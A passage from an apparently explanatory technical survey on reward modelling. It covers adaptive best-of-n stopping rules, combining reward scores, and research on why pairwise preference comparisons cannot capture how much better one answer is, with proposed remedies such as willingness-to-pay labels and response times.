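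Choosing n this way makes it likely that the sample contains a right answer, but the reward model still has to pick it.

### Stopping when another sample isn't worth its cost

A system can also decide during sampling when to stop. The simplest rule is to stop at the first acceptable answer, which requires a meaningful cut-off score. When Rho and Lee checked for a score above zero after each small batch, generation was over 22% faster on average, but there were more false acceptances than with their raised thresholds.

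Another rule compares the expected gain from one more sample with its cost. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, borrow it from Pandora's box, a problem in economics about when to stop opening boxes that each cost something and contain an unknown prize. If each sample costs c, the best policy is to stop once the top score reaches the value τ for which

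E[max(r − τ, 0)] = c

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and c is 0.005, then τ is 0.9 and the system draws ten samples on average.

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect this rule if the system calculates τ from those same scores, because τ shifts with them. However, the rule does depend on the scale of the scores. If the same answers had scores spread from 0 to 10, τ would move to the 96.8th percentile and the system would draw about 32 samples, even though the answers varied no more in quality. The rule therefore needs score gaps that mean the same thing for every prompt, but it doesn't need the absolute scores to have a fixed meaning.

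*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind. It assumes that a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution, estimates the mean and spread from the samples so far, and stops when the expected gain no longer justifies drawing another sample. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6.5 samples instead of 32, and its accuracy was 54.0% instead of 55.2%. LLaMA-3.2-3B averaged 15.8 samples and scored 32.8% instead of 33.4%. With the same average number of samples, BEACON was more accurate than best-of-n. Wan and colleagues warn that a miscalibrated reward model could make it stop at the wrong time.

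Kalayci and colleagues try to put different prompts on a common scale. They estimate the 99th percentile of a prompt's scores, κ, and convert each score r into an "acceptance rate" of 2σ(r − κ), capped at 1. An answer that scores 1 point below κ gets 0.54. Subtracting κ removes the free constant in each prompt's scores, but it also means that an answer near the top of a bad set gets an acceptance rate close to 1. In tests on 200 prompts, with four language models and two reward models, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than best-of-n to reach the same target acceptance rate, for targets of at least 0.75.

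Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use quantiles instead, which removes the unit as well as the constant. If the best answer so far is at quantile u, the expected gain in quantile from N more samples is

N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1)

The system draws a first batch of outputs and estimates u, the probability that a new output would score lower than the best one so far. It then uses u to decide whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. Eight more samples would raise u by 0.032 on average if u is 0.9, but by only 0.0004 if u is 0.99.

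In simulations with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset, this matched the average quantile of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer samples. It would have saved 25% if the system had known u exactly, but the system had to estimate each prompt's score distribution from a few answers. When the simulations also penalized waiting time, the saving ranged from nothing to 28%, depending on the size of the penalty and how much larger batches slowed the system down.

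Every prompt's quantiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so with exact quantiles the rule would draw the same number of samples on average for an easy prompt as for a hard one. It saves samples when an early answer happens to rank high, but quantiles don't show whether all the answers to a prompt are equally good or equally hopeless. Jacobson and colleagues note that for tasks such as maths, where rewards are comparable between prompts, a developer who wants the highest average accuracy should use the rewards themselves.

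### Combining several scores

Developers sometimes add the scores of two reward models and choose the answer with the highest total. The two models' scores must then be in the same unit, but they don't need the same zero point. Suppose the first model scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and the second scores them at 0 and 0.8. A wins by 2 to 1.8. If we double the second model's scores, B wins by 2.6 to 2, although neither model has changed its ranking. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for the prompt wouldn't change the winner, because it would shift every total equally.

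A stricter rule judges each answer by the lower of its two scores, for example to require that it be both helpful and safe. The two scores must then share a common level too. If the helpfulness model adds 10 points to its score for every answer to one prompt, the safety score alone may determine which answer is picked.

Weighted voting has the same problem. For questions with a short final answer, a system can group the samples that agree and add up their scores. If three samples give the answer 12 and score 1 each, while one gives 15 and scores 2.5, then 12 wins by 3 to 2.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every score makes 15 win by 2 to 1.5, yet comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show which set of scores is right. Weighting each vote by eʳ, where r is the score, removes the effect of the constant, but the winner then depends on the scale of the scores. In this example, 15 wins with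 the original scores, but 12 wins if they are all halved.

Averaging each answer's ranks under the two reward models would remove the constant and the unit, but a trivial difference in score could then count as much as a large one. Calibrated probabilities preserve the size of the differences and put both models on a common scale. If one model gives an answer a 90% chance of being helpful and the other gives it a 60% chance of being safe, the chance that it is both is 54%, as long as the two are independent. Independence is harder to assume for votes, because a language model may make the same mistake three times, and those three votes aren't separate pieces of evidence.

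## Can comparisons alone show how much better one answer is?

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so a training update that improves some answers can make others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reports this effect in a model trained with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers. The average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Deciding whether such an update is worthwhile requires knowing how much each improvement and each decline matters, and comparisons record only which answer was preferred.

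Their example compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a serious medical error on one prompt, and Model B improves the spelling and style of its answers to the other two. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, Model A is far better, even though Model B wins two of the three comparisons.

### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that learns only which of two answers is better can always find the model a developer would prefer. Suppose training can produce only two models, one that gives the better answer to prompt 1 and one that gives the better answer to prompt 2. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2. Their comparisons are identical no matter how many are collected, so any method gives both developers the same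 model, and one of them doesn't get the model they prefer.

The proof works only if the two models can't be combined. Best-of-n can combine them because it chooses separately for each prompt. In the medical example, a system could take one answer from each model for each prompt and keep the better one. With a correct ranking, it would return the corrected medical advice and both of the better-written answers, even without any information showing that the first gain was 500 times as large as each of the others.

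The size of the difference between answers matters again when one decision covers many prompts. A developer might have to choose between two reward models, one that ranks medical answers better and one that ranks style better. If the developer only counted correctly ordered pairs, a mistake about medicine would count as much as a mistake about style.

Comparisons don't show the size of the gaps between scores in a unit that all prompts share. The theorem doesn't mean that scores also need the right absolute level. Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer's preferences between models stay the same if we add a constant to all of one prompt's scores, or multiply every score for every prompt by the same positive number.

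Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat training as deciding which of a model's existing strategies to use for which prompts. The model can't always recognise the ideal strategy for a prompt in advance, so one strategy has to serve many prompts. They prove that with m strategies, a method that uses only comparisons can fall short of the best achievable average utility by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m, even with unlimited comparisons and no labelling errors.

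Comparisons most undervalue strategies that are reliable but rarely produce the best answer. Suppose a careful strategy always produces answers worth 0.8, while a quick one produces answers worth 0.9 on two-thirds of prompts and 0 on the rest. The quick strategy wins two-thirds of the comparisons, but its answers average only 0.6. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that backtracking, in which a model goes back to check and correct its reasoning, is one such careful strategy. For each of 50 questions, they paired two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. Gemini preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

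They also point to a remedy from voting theory, which is to add some numerical judgements. A number that grows only with (log m)² is enough to keep the loss below a constant factor.

### Can choice frequencies supply the missing sizes?

Real comparisons are noisy, and Bradley-Terry training infers how much better one answer is from how often people disagree. Each developer in the proof always gives the same verdict on a given pair of answers, so their verdicts don't contain this information. If they instead chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the one who cared more about prompt 1 would choose its better answer more consistently, and enough repeated verdicts would show that this developer cared more.

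Comparisons can show how much better an answer is only if people choose more consistently when more is at stake, which often isn't true. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would choose the better answer in both cases. If 99.9% did, Bradley-Terry would assign both improvements the same score gap, 6.9. Most datasets also contain only one verdict on each pair, so developers can't observe these frequencies directly.

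Zhao, Dai and Awasthi add that a developer has to know in advance exactly how the frequency of a choice relates to the strength of the preference. In another version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing an answer is its share of the two answers' total utility. People would then choose an answer with a utility of 0.2 over one with 0.1 in 67% of cases, and 0.8 over 0.4 just as often, although the second gain is four times as large. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that large losses are unavoidable in some cases under this version too.

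### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If an annotator names an amount w for replacing answer y with answer y′, the loss is

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

This method fits the difference between two answers' scores, but doesn't determine how high or low a prompt's scores are overall. With enough accurate data, it provably always finds the preferred model, assuming that $5 is worth five times as much to people as $1. The graded labels used in ordinal regression record some of the same information, but a top grade of "much better" could cover both a gain of 5 and a gain of 100.

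They collected over 25,000 of these judgements on pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators reported spending roughly 6% to 10% longer on each pair when they had to name an amount, which is worthwhile if the amounts are informative. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% lower squared error than one trained only on the winners. This test favours the first model, because it was trained on the kind of number it had to predict. But training on the amounts wouldn't have helped if they had been random.

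Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts don't follow the logistic distribution that Bradley-Terry implies. This is weaker evidence, because Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judgements of one pair, not for the gaps across a dataset.

Their most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could compare whole policies. Here, DPO in effect chooses the policy that wins on more prompts, while the new method chooses the one with the larger total value. In 83% of 401 cases, the annotator liked DPO's choice at least as much as the alternative, compared with 90% for the new method. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 33% for DPO and 92% for the new method. So the policy with more wins was usually a good choice, but when the other policy had the larger total value, annotators usually preferred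 that one.

They then trained Mistral-7B on the full dataset with each method. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained model favoured the answer that annotators preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Test | Trained on winners | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
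| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.7% | 56.4% |

As the theory predicts, the model trained on amounts didn't get more pairs right overall, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style. The evidence is weak, though, because both models were close to guessing on the first row and the results changed a lot with the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the first row became 50% and 65%, and with a stronger one, both figures fell to 34%.

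In a simulation where a reward model supplied the exact gaps in score between answers, training on those gaps gave 50% higher average reward than training only on which answer won. The amounts people say they would pay for a better answer are much noisier. Only five people labelled the data, and they agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. They also didn't have to pay the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research which finds that stated and paid amounts are usually not very different, but that research didn't concern chatbot answers. They propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put the annotators on a common scale. This would give someone who cares about every difference between answers the same weight as someone who finds them all trivial.

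### Inferring strength from response times

Even when annotators aren't asked how strongly they feel, their response times also give clues, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. But some people are faster than others, and some texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those made by one annotator, and uses only the order of the times. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, training encourages a larger score gap for the first pair.

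The method uses the Plackett-Luce ranking formula described earlier, but it ranks comparisons instead of answers. Each comparison's score is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A dummy item with a score of 0 always comes last, so the loss also rises if a preferred answer scores below its rival. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss.

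The comparisons in a group can come from different prompts, so this ranking provides some of the information that the impossibility theorem shows is missing. Under suitable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength can determine the true qualities up to a linear transformation. For example, suppose answer A has a quality of 0, answer C has a quality of 1, and answer B lies between them. If B beats A by more than C beats B, then B's quality must be above 0.5. Similar comparisons involving other answers narrow the range further.

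In tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to do as well. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the improvement came from the information in them. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the method on text, but they used agreement between annotators as the sign of preference strength. Their results therefore don't show how well real response times would work for chatbot answers, where much of the time goes on reading.

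### When people disagree about which answer is better

If quality means the average benefit to people with different tastes, comparisons may not even rank the answers to a single prompt correctly. Best-of-n chooses separately for each prompt, but that doesn't avoid the problem.

Suppose 15% of people would get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B. The other 85% would get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. A's average benefit is 0.15 and B's is 0.085. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks the answer they like more with probability σ(β × difference in benefit), with β = 5. The first group then chooses A 99% of the time, and the second chooses B 62% of the time, so B wins 53% of all comparisons. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would rank B first, and best-of-n would return B even though its average benefit is little more than half of A's.

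This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A gap of 0.1 moves the choice probability 12 points away from 50%, but a gap of 1 moves it only 49 points. Slight preferences therefore have about 2.5 times as much influence per unit of benefit as strong ones.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

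(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. The proof uses groups like those in the example, with sizes chosen so that people split evenly on every pair of answers. With β = 5, that happens when about 20% of people favour A. If many answers are like B, a method can then find A only by guessing.

The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that perfectly reliable choices contain no information about how strong a person's preferences are. Some noise helps distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

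Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the maximal lotteries described earlier, achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse: its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to its starting point. The exponential growth happens only when most of the training comparisons involve an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. The scores then fit that answer well but misjudge the answers the policy chooses between.

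*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, reports more optimistic results for a version of the method that clips extreme rewards. It concludes that training is close to optimal when the comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting policy's answers. When the distributions differ, the loss is fairly moderate unless the difference is extreme. The lower bound for all methods still applies, but these results make the exponential case look less typical of real training.

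All these bounds describe worst cases and matter less when people agree. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the policy is allowed to give it, their method's distortion for that group approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person. Allowing different answers for different groups reduced the average distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08.

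Asking each person to compare the same two answers twice can also reduce the loss. If each person gives one verdict and the result is an even split, everyone might be indifferent, or half might strongly favour each answer. A second verdict can help distinguish these cases, because people with strong preferences tend to repeat their choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then pursue goals other than the highest average, such as avoiding answers that please half of people and annoy the rest.

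Response times can help even if each person makes only one choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence drifts randomly towards one option or the other until it reaches a boundary. The drift is faster when the difference in utility is larger. If we ignore the times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry.

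Echenique and colleagues can estimate the average utility difference as accurately as they like, given enough people, by combining choices with response times. Their method assumes that everyone has the same decision boundary, which roughly means that everyone is equally cautious. They tested it on simulated data and on real choices between rewards received at different times. Estimates from choices alone stopped improving at a fixed error, while theirs did about as well as a version that was given the boundary. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

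### Does true quality have a size?

Sriraman and Block raise the more basic question of whether answers have any true numerical quality beyond their order if people can only compare them. One essay may be better than another without being better by any particular amount.

Whitfill and Slocum derive such numbers from a developer's preferences between whole models, so they don't have to assume that the numbers exist. The preferences have to meet four conditions. The developer can compare any two models, the preferences never form a cycle, they don't jump when a model changes slightly, and mixing two models with the same third model doesn't reverse which one the developer prefers. A classic result in decision theory then guarantees that every answer can be given a numerical value so that the developer always prefers the model with the higher expected total. On this account, a number describes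 the trade-offs someone would accept and doesn't have to be a property of the essay.

The disagreement is then about whether anyone has preferences like these. A developer may have no settled view about how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one dangerous error. Whitfill and Slocum themselves say an annotator might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer. A developer who judges a model only by its worst answer also breaks the fourth condition, so no set of values added up across prompts could represent that preference.

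If answers can be ranked by quality but the differences between them have no size, best-of-n works just as well on a single prompt, because it needs only the ranking. Average quality no longer makes sense as a goal, but win rate still does, and Sriraman and Block prove that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate. Scores could still be calibrated as probabilities, such as the chance that a person would accept an answer, but not as amounts of quality.

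Win rate still involves trade-offs between prompts, however. Averaging it gives every prompt the same weight, so Model B wins overall by beating Model A on two prompts out of three, even though it leaves the medical error in place. A developer who would still release Model A is judging how large the differences in quality are, even if they can't put a number on them.
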